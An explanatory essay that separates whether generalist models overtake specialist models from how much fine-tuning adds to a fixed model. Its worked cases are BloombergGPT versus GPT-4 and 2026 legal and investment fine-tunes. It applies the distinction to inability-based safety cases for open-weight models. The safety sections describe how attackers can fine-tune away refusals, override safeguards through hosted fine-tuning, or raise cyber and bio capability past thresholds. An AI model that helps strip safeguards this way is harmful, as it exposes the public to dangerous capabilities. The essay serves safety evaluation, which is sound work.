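# Specialist models being overtaken and the capability fine-tuning can still add: two questions often confused

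## The two questions and the safety claim they bear on

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished AI model. Companies use it to make a general-purpose model better at law, medicine or finance, and safety researchers use it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make a model. Some general-purpose models now outperform older models built for a single field. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, beat BloombergGPT, a model for finance, on most financial tests. To find out whether fine-tuning is adding less and less, researchers have to measure how much it improves a given model, which such comparisons don't do. The distinction matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill.

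### Fine-tuning and open weights

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Whatever it has learned sits in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them: gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has about 117 billion. The base model is the model that fine-tuning starts from, and it may already have learned to follow instructions. (Some researchers keep the term for a model fresh from its original training on raw text.)

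Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in one of three main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a trainer gives the model tasks paired with good answers and adjusts the weights until it produces similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the trainer scores the model's own attempts and makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In continued pretraining, the trainer trains the model on a large body of raw text from one field, using the same next-word objective as in the original training.

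What a failed attempt shows depends on the training method. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) called supervised fine-tuning the gold standard for showing that a model cannot do something. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward but does not directly push a model to explore intelligently, so a model that rarely succeeds may learn little from it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) nevertheless preferred reinforcement learning when they tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they reported that they had briefly tried supervised fine-tuning for cybersecurity and found it minimally effective.

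A specialist is a model trained or fine-tuned for one field or task. A generalist is a model trained for general use and applied to a field without further training. A later generalist overtakes an earlier specialist when it scores higher in the specialist's field.

Who can fine-tune a model depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, where it can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off users. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), users can then copy the model, modify it, fine-tune it, host it themselves or pass it on, all without the developer seeing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot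 take them back once they are out. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models as a hosted service, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can use it to override a model's safeguards.

These worries matter because the most advanced open models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

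### The inability argument

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written safety cases, and AI developers have begun to do the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The simplest argument AI developers can make is an inability argument, that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing even if someone tries to make it. Clymer and colleagues compare the model to a robber who will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. A robber in jail will not steal it either, but that is a control argument, which depends on the jail being secure.

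Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, observed that developers were largely relying on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch such an argument, in which the developer sets red lines, which are capabilities the model must not have, and offers evidence that the model has none of them.

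Goemans and colleagues work through one such argument for cyberattacks. They start with a risk model that names an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In their example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would. Because this can't be tested on a real power grid, the developer picks safe proxy tasks that should predict success in a real attack. The example uses capture-the-flag challenges, which the model passes only if it breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string. The developer then sets a threshold score that separates a novice from an apprentice, ideally based on experiments with real people using only internet search. Finally, the developer runs the model on the tasks. If it scores below the threshold, the developer concludes that it cannot raise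 a novice to apprentice level and therefore poses no unacceptable risk of this kind.

A developer cannot check every conceivable attack this way. Goemans and colleagues therefore advise starting with the risk models that demand the least skill. They reason that a system unable to help with a basic attack is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. Each step of the argument can still fail. The tasks may be poor predictors, or the threshold may be in the wrong place. The testers may also have fallen short on elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or training.

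Careful versions of the argument already include fine-tuning under this heading. Clymer and colleagues require that the model fail the proxy tasks "even after being fine-tuned to do so". Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of the most demanding standard of elicitation, and want testers to keep refining prompts, tools and training until further effort brings diminishing returns. A cruder version omits all of this. The developer tests the model, finds it below the threshold and concludes that it is safe.

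The crude version is flawed for an open-weight model, because an attacker may not use the same model that the developer tested. Wallace and colleagues criticized earlier open-weight releases for this reason. The developers of those releases had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests, but an attacker can train the refusals away and can also train the model in the dangerous field itself.

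OpenAI treated the two questions separately when it assessed gpt-oss-120b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the default model fell short of the company's "High" capability level in all three areas it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI then examined whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, which the default model's scores alone could not establish. It built and tested fine-tuned versions without releasing them, and its safety advisory group concluded that they did not reach High either.

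Other developers and advisers have taken similar positions. Tse and colleagues hold that an open-weight model's dangerous capability is whatever a well-resourced actor can extract from it through fine-tuning, and the Singapore Consensus likewise includes malicious fine-tuning in any worst-case assessment. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the American company's tests for the 2026 release of its open-weight Inkling models included a fine-tuning study meant to bring out their worst-case capabilities. Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Management Policy* (Yicai, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer's December 2026 policy requires every model headed for open release to be tested without the guardrails that protect DeepSeek's own online service. Such testing better reflects what a downloader initially gets, but removing outside filters does not change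 the weights, so it does not by itself show what further training could add.

Fine-tuning can raise a score by uncovering a skill the model already had or by teaching it a new one. Clymer and colleagues address these at separate steps of their argument. They propose quick fine-tuning as a check for hidden skills, and treat new skills as something that may arise after release, when outsiders train the model on fresh data. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker, or to anyone who wants to know whether the resulting model is over the threshold.

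### Measured capability, fine-tuned capability and headroom

Four symbols are enough to state the problem exactly. They all refer to the same test, or the same set of proxy tasks, scored on the same scale.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S(M) | Measured capability | The best score of model M reached in an evaluation without changing its weights |
| F(M, b) | Fine-tuned capability | The best score of model M after fine-tuning within budget b |
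| H(M, b) | Headroom | F(M, b) − S(M), the score that fine-tuning within budget b adds |
| T | Threshold | The capability level above which the inability argument no longer holds |

The crude inability argument shows that S(M) is below T, but if others can fine-tune the model, the developer has to show that F(M, b) is below T.

The budget b covers data, computing power and skill, and has no single right value. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four tiers. Ordinary users do not modify the weights. Skilled developers work on a single machine with published tools such as LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model, and well-resourced actors have money, computing power and private data comparable to a model developer's. Giving each tier its own F is not enough, because one person in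 a higher tier can fine-tune a model and post the result for others to download, which raises what everyone in the lower tiers can do.

Wallace and colleagues set their budget near the top of this range. They imagined an adversary with strong technical knowledge, the ability to collect data in the dangerous field and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. Some attackers may still have resources that no tester has. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state whose private database of software vulnerabilities could supply better training examples than any outside evaluator could. A tester who fine-tunes a model therefore learns that F is at least as high as the score reached, but has to judge how much higher it might be.

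### Overtaking and headroom as separate questions

The overtaking question asks whether a later generalist does better than an earlier specialist in the specialist's own field. If G is the generalist and P the specialist, it asks whether

S(G) > S(P).

The headroom question asks how much fine-tuning adds to one particular model. The base is fixed, meaning that the tester measures the same model before and after and changes nothing but the fine-tuning. In symbols, it asks for the size of

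H(M, b) = F(M, b) − S(M).

Suppose an older base model, A, scores 40 on a test, and a company fine-tunes it into a specialist that scores 55. Two years later a new generalist, B, scores 70 without fine-tuning, overtaking the specialist by 15 points. A's headroom, the gain from fine-tuning it, was also 15 points, but only by coincidence. If A had started at 50 and the specialist had still scored 55, the headroom would have been 5 points and B's lead would have been the same. We also can't infer B's own headroom from these scores. Fine-tuning might raise B to 71, or to 88. If the danger threshold for this test were 80, a developer who wanted to release B's weights would need to know whether fine-tuning could take B past it.

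An overtaken specialist is even less informative about what fine-tuning can add if its makers trained it from scratch, because there is no base model score to compare with.

A natural follow-up to the headroom question is whether headroom shrinks as base models get stronger. This is the claim people usually have in mind when they say that fine-tuning adds less and less. It may well be true of some tasks and false of others. In symbols, given that S(B) is greater than S(A), it asks whether

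H(B, b) < H(A, b),

with the same test and the same budget on both sides. Settling it takes four scores: A before and after fine-tuning, and B before and after. A report of overtaking supplies two of them at most, the "after" score of the old base and the "before" score of the new one. The starting point of A is often missing, and B's score after fine-tuning nearly always is, since the whole interest of the result lies in B having won without any.

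The two questions are easily confused because people describe both situations in the same words. A bank that paid for a specialist model and then watched a general model beat it will say that fine-tuning stopped being worth it, and so will an engineer who fine-tunes the new model and gains half a point. The engineer has measured headroom, the capability fine-tuning can still add, at least for one method and one budget. The bank has learned something useful about what to buy, but it hasn't measured headroom unless it also fine-tuned the new model.

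## What the comparison of BloombergGPT with GPT-4 shows

People who doubt the value of specialised training often cite BloombergGPT. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in a LinkedIn post that the model had led a number of firms to train their own. GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, then beat it on almost all finance tasks, he wrote. Mollick saw this as part of a pattern of the best generalist models beating specialist ones in their own fields, and warned firms that their private data may be less useful than they think. How far the result supports these conclusions depends on exactly what the researchers compared.

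### How Bloomberg built its model

Bloomberg sells financial data and news, and wanted a language model suited to that work. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, March 2023) describes the result, a model with about 50 billion parameters, or weights. Bloomberg trained it on 569 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

Slightly more than half of the training corpus was financial text from 2007 to July 2022: web pages, news, company filings and press releases. The rest was general material such as Wikipedia, books and computer code. Financial web pages made up 42 percent of the corpus, while Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis made up only 0.7 percent. The model is therefore a weaker test of Mollick's point about private data than it might seem. Training ran for 53 days on 512 graphics processors, and *FinLoRA* (Wang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) puts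 the cost at about $2.7 million.

Bloomberg built its model using the software and architecture (the layout of a model's calculations) of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that a collaboration of hundreds of researchers had released in 2022. It trained its own weights from random values instead of starting from BLOOM's.

### Why BloombergGPT has no "before" score

Wu and colleagues called their model "BLOOM-style", and some later reviewers took this to mean that Bloomberg had started from BLOOM itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) describes BloombergGPT as "built upon the BLOOM model". *A Survey of Large Language Models in Finance (FinLLMs)*, by Lee, Stevens and colleagues (2024), lists BLOOM as BloombergGPT's "backbone". The same column lists LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, for specialist models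 that did start from LLaMA's weights. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024) and *Large Language Model Adaptation for Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2024) correctly state that Bloomberg trained the model from scratch and borrowed only the architecture.

The mistake matters because it treats BLOOM's scores as "before" scores for BloombergGPT, which has none. *Large Language Models in Finance* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2023) correctly lists BloombergGPT among models trained from scratch, but then counts BLOOM among the "original models" that it improved on. On five public finance tests, BLOOM averages 54.35 and BloombergGPT 62.51, and the paper treats the difference as an improvement. On Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, the averages are 33.39 and 62.47, which the paper takes as a sign that even a small amount of private text can produce a large gain.

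Neither difference measures how much capability fine-tuning can still add. BLOOM has three and a half times as many parameters as BloombergGPT and took more than twice the computing power to train, but only about a third of its training text was English. The 8-point gap on the public tests reflects all of these differences as well as the effect of the financial text. To isolate that effect, Bloomberg would have had to train a second model of the same size for the same time on general text alone, but Wu and colleagues compared their model only with three existing ones. Even that experiment would have measured what financial text adds during original training, which is a different quantity from what fine-tuning adds to a finished model.

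BloombergGPT was trained from scratch, so there is no base model against which to measure a gain. Bloomberg could have used it as a base, fine-tuned it for each task and measured the improvement. But Wu and colleagues tested it only by prompting, and the company did not release the weights for others to try.

FinPythia is a specialist that does have a before score. Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad (2023), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models*, took Pythia, an open general-purpose model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on 24 billion tokens of financial news and company filings. Its average on four finance tests rose from 50.64 to 54.83, with gains on three tests and an 8-point drop on the fourth. Because the team tested the same model before and after, the 4-point gain is relevant to the headroom question, but it isn't very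 secure. When they repeated their tests ten times on a smaller Pythia model, changing the worked examples in the prompt, that model's average had a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

### GPT-4 against BloombergGPT, test by test

The comparison with GPT-4 comes from *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), by Li, Chan and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan. They ran GPT-4 and the model behind ChatGPT on eight sets of financial test questions. They copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, which covered five of the eight tests, rather than running the model themselves. For each test, they also gave the score of a smaller model trained for that one task.

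The table below gives GPT-4's best result on each test. The question-answering scores are accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. The other scores are versions of F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds.

| Test | Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | Judge whether a news sentence is good or bad for investors | 86 | 51 | 84 (FinBERT) |
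| FiQA | Judge the sentiment towards a named target | 88.11 | 75.07 | 87.09 (RoBERTa-large) |
| TweetFinSent | Judge the sentiment of a tweet towards a stock | 72.12 | – | 71.96 (RoBERTa-Twitter) |
| Headlines | Answer yes-or-no questions about gold-price headlines | 86.00 | 82.20 | 95.36 (BERT) |
| Entity recognition | Find people, places and organisations in loan agreements | 56.71 | 60.82 | 82.70 (CRF) |
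| REFinD | Name the relation between two entities in a company filing | 46.87 | – | 56.30 (Luke-base) |
| FinQA | Answer a question that needs arithmetic on an earnings report | 78.03 | – | 68.90 (FinQANet) |
| ConvFinQA | Answer a chain of such questions | 76.48 | 43.41 | 61.24 (FinQANet) |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five public tests used for both models. Its lead was very large on PhraseBank and ConvFinQA, moderate on FiQA and small on headlines, while BloombergGPT did better on entity recognition. Mollick's "almost all finance tasks" therefore refers to four of five public tests. Bloomberg also had twelve internal tests, which Li and colleagues did not use. Five of these measure sentiment, and BloombergGPT led other models by far more on them than on the public tests. However, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that its training corpus probably contained the texts from these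 five tests, without the answers.

The right-hand column shows that some specialist models beat GPT-4. A BERT model fine-tuned for headlines beat it by 9 points. BERT is a language model that Google introduced in 2018, and its standard version has 110 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than BloombergGPT. Luke-base, another small fine-tuned model, beat GPT-4 by 9 points at naming relations. A conditional random field (CRF), an older statistical method for labelling words in a sequence, beat it by 26 points at entity recognition, but only after training on loan agreements like those in the test. The CRF scored just 17.20 after training on general text. GPT-4 and the small models nearly tied on the sentiment tests. GPT-4 clearly beat the small models only on the two question-answering tests, which need several steps of reasoning.

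Li and colleagues recommended generalists for relatively simple tasks, but still regarded pretraining followed by fine-tuning as a leading option for structured tasks such as entity recognition. Their study is the source of the popular claim that generalists have made financial specialists obsolete, yet several specialists beat the generalists in it on some tasks.

### How comparable the scores are

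Because Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from another paper, they could only approximate the conditions behind them. Bloomberg's version of the headlines test has nine questions per headline, such as whether the price went up, and the version available to Li and colleagues has six. On FiQA, each team held back its own fifth of the data for testing. On entity recognition, Li and colleagues had only 98 test samples, few for judging a 4-point difference.

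On ConvFinQA, a later question often depends on an earlier one. Bloomberg gave its model the correct answers to the earlier questions, whereas Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 its own earlier answers, so one mistake could lead to others. GPT-4 scored 33 points higher despite the harder conditions, so its real lead was probably larger.

Xie and colleagues give a rough idea of how much such details can matter. They ran two public models that Bloomberg had also tested, GPT-NeoX and OPT-66B, on FLARE, a public set of finance tests that uses the same underlying data. The models were identical, so any change in score came from the prompts, the choice of test questions or the scoring. GPT-NeoX's score on FiQA rose from 50.59 in Bloomberg's tests to 73.86 in FLARE, while OPT-66B's score on headlines fell from 79.41 to 61.36. Xie and colleagues concluded that they could not fairly compare their own models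 with BloombergGPT.

The next table sets GPT-4's lead on each test beside the larger of the two shifts that Xie and colleagues found.

| Test | GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT | Largest shift for an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 35 | 9 |
| FiQA | 13 | 23 |
| Headlines | 4 | 18 |
| Entity recognition | −4 | 14 |
| ConvFinQA | 33 | not tested |

Li and colleagues tried to follow Bloomberg's procedure and FLARE did not, so the right-hand column probably overstates the error in their comparison. Still, GPT-4's wins on PhraseBank and ConvFinQA are too large for test conditions to explain, and it was probably the better model on these tests overall. The claim that it won four out of five is weaker than it looks, because the results on headlines and entity recognition could easily have gone the other way.

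The models also differed in almost every way that might affect a score. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, but Lee, Stevens and colleagues give an estimate of 1.7 trillion parameters, about 34 times as many as BloombergGPT has. Li and colleagues suggested that size might explain the result. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg described its model, although Li and colleagues tested the version available in July 2023. GPT-4's lead therefore reflects its larger size and different training more than the passage of time.

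An underappreciated difference is that Bloomberg trained its model only to predict the next word, while OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with human feedback. This is a kind of reinforcement learning in which people's judgements of the answers supply the reward. It is also fine-tuning, although not in finance. A model that has learned to follow instructions does better on a test that consists of instructions, and the effect can be sizeable even when the training contains no financial text.

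In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) tested LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from February 2023 with about 7 billion parameters, on the same five public tests that Bloomberg had used. Further training on general instructions alone raised its average score from 58.6 to 62.2, almost level with BloombergGPT's 62.5. Some of GPT-4's advantage over BloombergGPT, which people cite as evidence against fine-tuning, may therefore come from fine-tuning.

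### What follows when a generalist overtakes a specialist

Even a perfectly controlled comparison would support less than people draw from this one. Suppose that the specialist P came from fine-tuning an old base model A. The newer generalist G has overtaken it, so

S(G) > S(P).

Subtracting A's score from both sides gives

S(G) − S(A) > S(P) − S(A).

The left side is the progress from the old base to the new one, and the right side is the gain this specialist made over its base. So progress between bases exceeded the gain from one particular round of specialised training. BloombergGPT had no base model, so there is no A, and the comparison shows only that GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on most of the tests.

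The inequality does not limit what fine-tuning could have done for the old base. P is one attempt, with one method and one set of data. If the budget b covers what its makers spent, then

F(A, b) ≥ S(P),

which is only a lower limit. A better attempt on A might have beaten G.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, how much LLaMA-7B improved in finance depended on how it was trained. Continued pretraining on plain financial news lowered its average on the five tests slightly, from 58.6 to 57.6. When they rewrote the news as reading-comprehension exercises and mixed in general instructions, the average rose to 63.4. When they instead fine-tuned the original LLaMA-7B on training examples for each task, going through the examples once, it averaged 79.9. Fine-tuning therefore added about 21 points to a model with a seventh of BloombergGPT's parameters, although someone who had seen only the first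 result would have concluded that the model had no room to improve in finance.

GPT-4 averages 78.7 on the same five tests, based on the scores Li and colleagues reported. A small open model from early 2023, fine-tuned separately for each task, could therefore roughly match GPT-4 on average. The two averages come from different teams using different test questions, so the 1-point difference is not meaningful. The fine-tuned LLaMA-7B was well ahead on headlines (95.7 to 86.0) and entity recognition (77.5 to 56.7), but well behind on ConvFinQA (58.1 to 76.5). Still, the result makes it hard to argue from GPT-4's victory over BloombergGPT that specialised training could achieve little with the models of the time.

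We also can't infer the new base's headroom from overtaking, because the inequality does not include F(G, b). The only limit on H(G, b) is the test's maximum score. GPT-4 scored 86 out of 100 on headlines, so fine-tuning could add at most 14 points there. BERT scored 95.36 on the same test, which suggests that a model trained on the task could gain a good part of those 14 points. The same training would probably have improved GPT-4's score, but Li and colleagues did not fine-tune it.

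Wang and colleagues did fine-tune a later generalist, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small closed model that Google released about two years after BloombergGPT. They fine-tuned it through Google's own service and tested it before and after on 19 sets of financial questions, including news sentiment, professional exams and the coded data in company filings. Its average score rose from 58.97 to 71.08, but the results varied widely. On a set of financial maths problems its score rose from 19 to 66, while on the first level of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam it fell from 56 to 52.

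Wang and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The best version took about 15 hours to train on four graphics processors, cost around $15, and averaged 74.74. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model tested without fine-tuning, averaged 63.39. On these tests a cheap specialist beat a strong generalist, the reverse of the BloombergGPT result. More recent specialists have also beaten general models. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT*, a 2026 model from the hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines scored 84.7 percent, compared with 78.2 percent for the best general model tested.

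A specialist model's win over a general model doesn't measure how much fine-tuning can add, and neither does its loss. The fine-tuned Llama's 11-point lead over GPT-4o compares models with different bases, as does GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT. Llama's gain has to be measured from its own score before fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues put at 37.05. That would make the gain nearly 38 points, but the starting score looks too low. Before fine-tuning, the model got 13 percent on the first-level CFA exam, where each question has three options and guessing would earn about 33 percent. Most likely it often failed to answer in the required format, and part of the gain came from learning the format. The same formatting problem affects measurements of fine-tuned medical models. Measuring how much fine-tuning can add therefore requires an accurate starting score as well as a fixed base.

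The BloombergGPT case is of almost no use for an inability argument, because it provides no estimate of F(M, b), the score that has to stay below the threshold. A developer therefore can't conclude, from the fact that generalists now beat specialists, that an attacker would gain little by turning an open-weight model into a specialist in some dangerous field. The case does show that S, the untouched model's score, is rising from one base model to the next. This leaves less distance between S and the threshold, so a given amount of headroom becomes more dangerous.

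### Questions to ask about a comparison

Most confusion of this kind clears up with a few questions about how the researchers got their numbers.

1. Did both scores come from the same starting weights? A shared architecture or a similar name is not enough, as the confusion over BLOOM shows. If the weights differ, the gap between the scores isn't headroom, whichever model won.
2. Did one team test both models under the same conditions? That means the same questions, the same prompts and worked examples, and the same scoring. If a score comes from someone else's paper, look for a third model that both teams tested and see how far its scores differ.
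3. Do the models date from the same time? If one is newer, its lead includes whatever else developers learned in between. For a closed model, the date of the test matters as well as the date of release, because companies update models without changing their names.
4. Did anyone fine-tune the generalist too, on the same data as the specialist? Without that score, the comparison may help a buyer choose between the two models, but it can't tell anyone how much more capable the generalist could become.

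## Legal and investment models of 2026, where both questions can be asked

BloombergGPT has no base model to compare it with, but several specialist models from 2026 do. Their makers fine-tuned open-weight models and published scores from before and after. We can therefore ask both questions about them, and the answers vary independently.

Two of these models became well known through a July column in the Financial Times, which asked whether smaller AI models threaten the big technology companies (Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor, 2026; Arabic edition, *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*). In the first example, Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, and Fireworks AI, which trains and hosts open models, had fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion weights. The columnists reported an improvement of about 40 percent, which brought the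 model level with the best generalists at an eleventh of the cost. But a new version of Anthropic's Claude Opus had come out days before the results and retaken the lead. The second example was Bridgewater and Thinking Machines' investment model, whose advantage the columnists thought might last longer.

### What the 40 percent means

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) has 1,250 tasks of the kind a law firm partner gives a junior lawyer. The model receives a short instruction and a folder of client documents, and must produce finished work such as a memo. Another AI model grades the work against a list of criteria, often dozens per task. The two scores are the share of criteria the model passes and the share of tasks on which it passes every criterion.

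Fireworks ran Kimi K2.6 on the benchmark, kept the attempts that met the grading criteria and used them for supervised fine-tuning. It then tested the model on 100 tasks.

| Model | Tasks fully passed, of 100 | Criteria passed | Cost of running the 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 86.3% | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | 15 | 87.6% | $84 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | 89.2% | $121 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 89.2% | $560 |
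| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 91.1% | $954 |

Going from 11 tasks to 15 is a relative increase of 36 percent, which is evidently where "about 40 percent" comes from. The gain is only 4 points, and the share of criteria passed rose by just 1.3 points. A relative figure makes any gain look large when the starting score is low. Headroom is a difference between two scores, so the gain in points is the more appropriate measure.

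Chance could also have produced a gain of four tasks. In the most favourable case, the fine-tuned model passed all 11 tasks that the base model passed, plus four more. If fine-tuning had made no real difference, each of those four changes would have been equally likely to go either way, with a one-in-eight chance of all four going in the same direction. A separate reinforcement learning run ended at 88.6 percent of criteria, but the score was noisy and jumped by nearly 2 points in one step near the end.

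The "eleventh of the cost" compares the prices of running each model on the test, $84 and $954, which don't include training. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's summary of the column, mistakenly describes it as a share of the cost of training a frontier model.

The fine-tuned Kimi led Opus 4.7 by only one task and trailed it on criteria passed. Harvey (2026) announced on May 28 that Opus 4.8 fully passed 10.4 percent of LAB tasks, compared with 7.1 percent for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 had scored 14 percent in Fireworks' test, so the two tests must have differed in their tasks or conditions, and neither company reported a direct comparison between Opus 4.8 and the fine-tuned Kimi. Still, if Opus 4.8 had improved by a similar amount on Fireworks' 100 tasks, it would have passed between 17 and 21 of them, so it probably did overtake the specialist. But the column overstates the size of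 the gain when it describes a large one disappearing within days.

### Larger gains from harder training

Harvey got much more out of fine-tuning when it trained more intensively. In June 2026, Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* described an experiment on GLM-5.1, another Chinese open-weight model. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, used reinforcement learning on all of the model's weights. After training, the model fully passed 12.6 percent of tasks, up from 5.9 percent, and met 91.3 percent of criteria, up from 85.3 percent. All four scores came from the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools, files and instructions.

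This specialist passed more criteria than Opus 4.8, the best generalist, but fully passed slightly fewer tasks. A lawyer who wants a finished memo would choose Opus, while one who plans to check and correct the draft might prefer the specialist. The headroom was substantial on both scores.

Some of the gain came from basic improvements. After training, the model passed roughly 600 more of the test's criteria, out of about 10,000. It gained 185 passes by learning to use its tools properly and always hand in a document, and 243 by giving exact figures where it had rounded or miscalculated.

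In August, Harvey introduced Tenet, a specialist model it had trained with Fireworks from a newer base model, Kimi K3. The training used about 1,750 practice tasks and ran for two months on roughly 150 graphics processors. According to Fireworks, the share of tasks fully passed rose from 10.8 to 19.7 percent on LAB and from 9.3 to 11.3 percent on a related test of contract work. Tenet ranked second on LAB and first on the contracts test, although it had gained much more on LAB. The contracts test has only 50 tasks, so the 2-point gain there amounts to one task.

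Tenet therefore ranked first on contracts because its competitors were weak there, even though training had hardly improved its score. The same training run produced a large gain elsewhere without putting it first. The 9-point figure is somewhat uncertain because Harvey took Kimi K3's starting score from Vals AI, a company that tests models, and ran Tenet itself in a slightly modified harness. The contracts scores all came from Harvey's own runs.

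A gain from changing the harness can also be mistaken for a gain from fine-tuning. On APEX Agents, an outside test of corporate legal work that Tenet had not seen in training, Tenet scored 74.0 percent in Harvey's own harness. The untrained Kimi K3 scored 67.5 percent in the same harness, so fine-tuning can account for only 6.5 points. Comparing Tenet with Kimi K3's published score of 58.8 percent would give a gain of about 15 points, but that includes the effect of the harness. S is the untrained model's best score, so the right starting point is 67.5 percent.

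Fine-tuning can also greatly improve a model that remains far behind the leaders. Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* reported in May that a short run of reinforcement learning raised the share of criteria met by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 42.5 to 63.0 percent. This is the largest gain in percentage points among the legal models, but larger models with no legal training reached 85 percent or more in Harvey's other tests.

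### The investment model's starting score

Bridgewater's investors read a constant stream of news, research and emails, and the company wanted a model to sort it for them. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks from this work. They include deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor, deciding whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and finding where the boilerplate begins in a document or an email. The correct answer is the one Bridgewater's investors gave.

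The company started with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from China, and trained it by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Average accuracy over the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Leading generalists, plain prompts | about 50% |
| Leading generalists, expert prompts | mid-70s |
| Best generalist, best prompt | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before fine-tuning | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after a first, standard round of training | 73.5% |
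| Qwen3-235B after the final training method | 84.7% |

The specialist led the best generalist by 6.5 points, so it had not been overtaken as of June 2026. The headroom question requires a comparison with the untrained Qwen, which scored 44.8, so the apparent gain from training is almost 40 points.

The true headroom is probably smaller, because the untrained Qwen may have been scored with a plain prompt. The companies did not specify which prompt they used, but its score is close to what the generalists got with plain prompts. Instructions from Bridgewater's experts raised the generalists' scores by about 25 points. If Qwen was scored with a plain prompt and would have improved as much, its starting point would be around 70 and its headroom around 15 points. Even if good prompts could have brought it level with the best generalist, fine-tuning would still have added 6.5 points and cut errors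 by 30 percent. The headroom therefore lies between 6.5 and 40 points.

Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the fine-tuning service that Bridgewater used, so it benefits when people believe that fine-tuning works. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* also pointed out that the results come from the companies' own evaluation. Neither fact is a reason to dismiss the result, but the companies left out the score most likely to make it look less impressive, which is the untrained Qwen's score with a clearly identified expert prompt.

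The size of the gain also depended heavily on the training method. After the standard first round, the model was still behind the best generalist. Bridgewater then changed how it mixed the six tasks during training, how it calculated each update to the weights, and how it kept the model close to its own best earlier version. Leaving out any one of these changes lowered accuracy to between 72 and 75 percent. A team that stopped after the first round would have underestimated the headroom by 11 points.

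### The cases side by side

The next table sorts the cases by both questions. A gain of at least 5 points counts as large. That threshold is arbitrary, and a 5-point gain means different things on different tests, so the table is only a rough guide.

| | Large headroom | Small headroom |
|---|---|---|
| **Overtaken, or behind from the start** | GLM-5.1 on tasks fully passed (+6.7); Tenet on the main legal benchmark (+8.9); Qwen3.5-9B (+20.5) | Kimi K2.6 (+4, probably overtaken); several open medical models |
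| **Ahead when last compared** | Bridgewater's Qwen3 (+6.5 to +40); GLM-5.1 on criteria passed (+6.0) | Tenet on contracts (+2) |

The medical models are in the top right because they barely improved on their bases once testers prompted both versions well, and stronger generalists outscored them.

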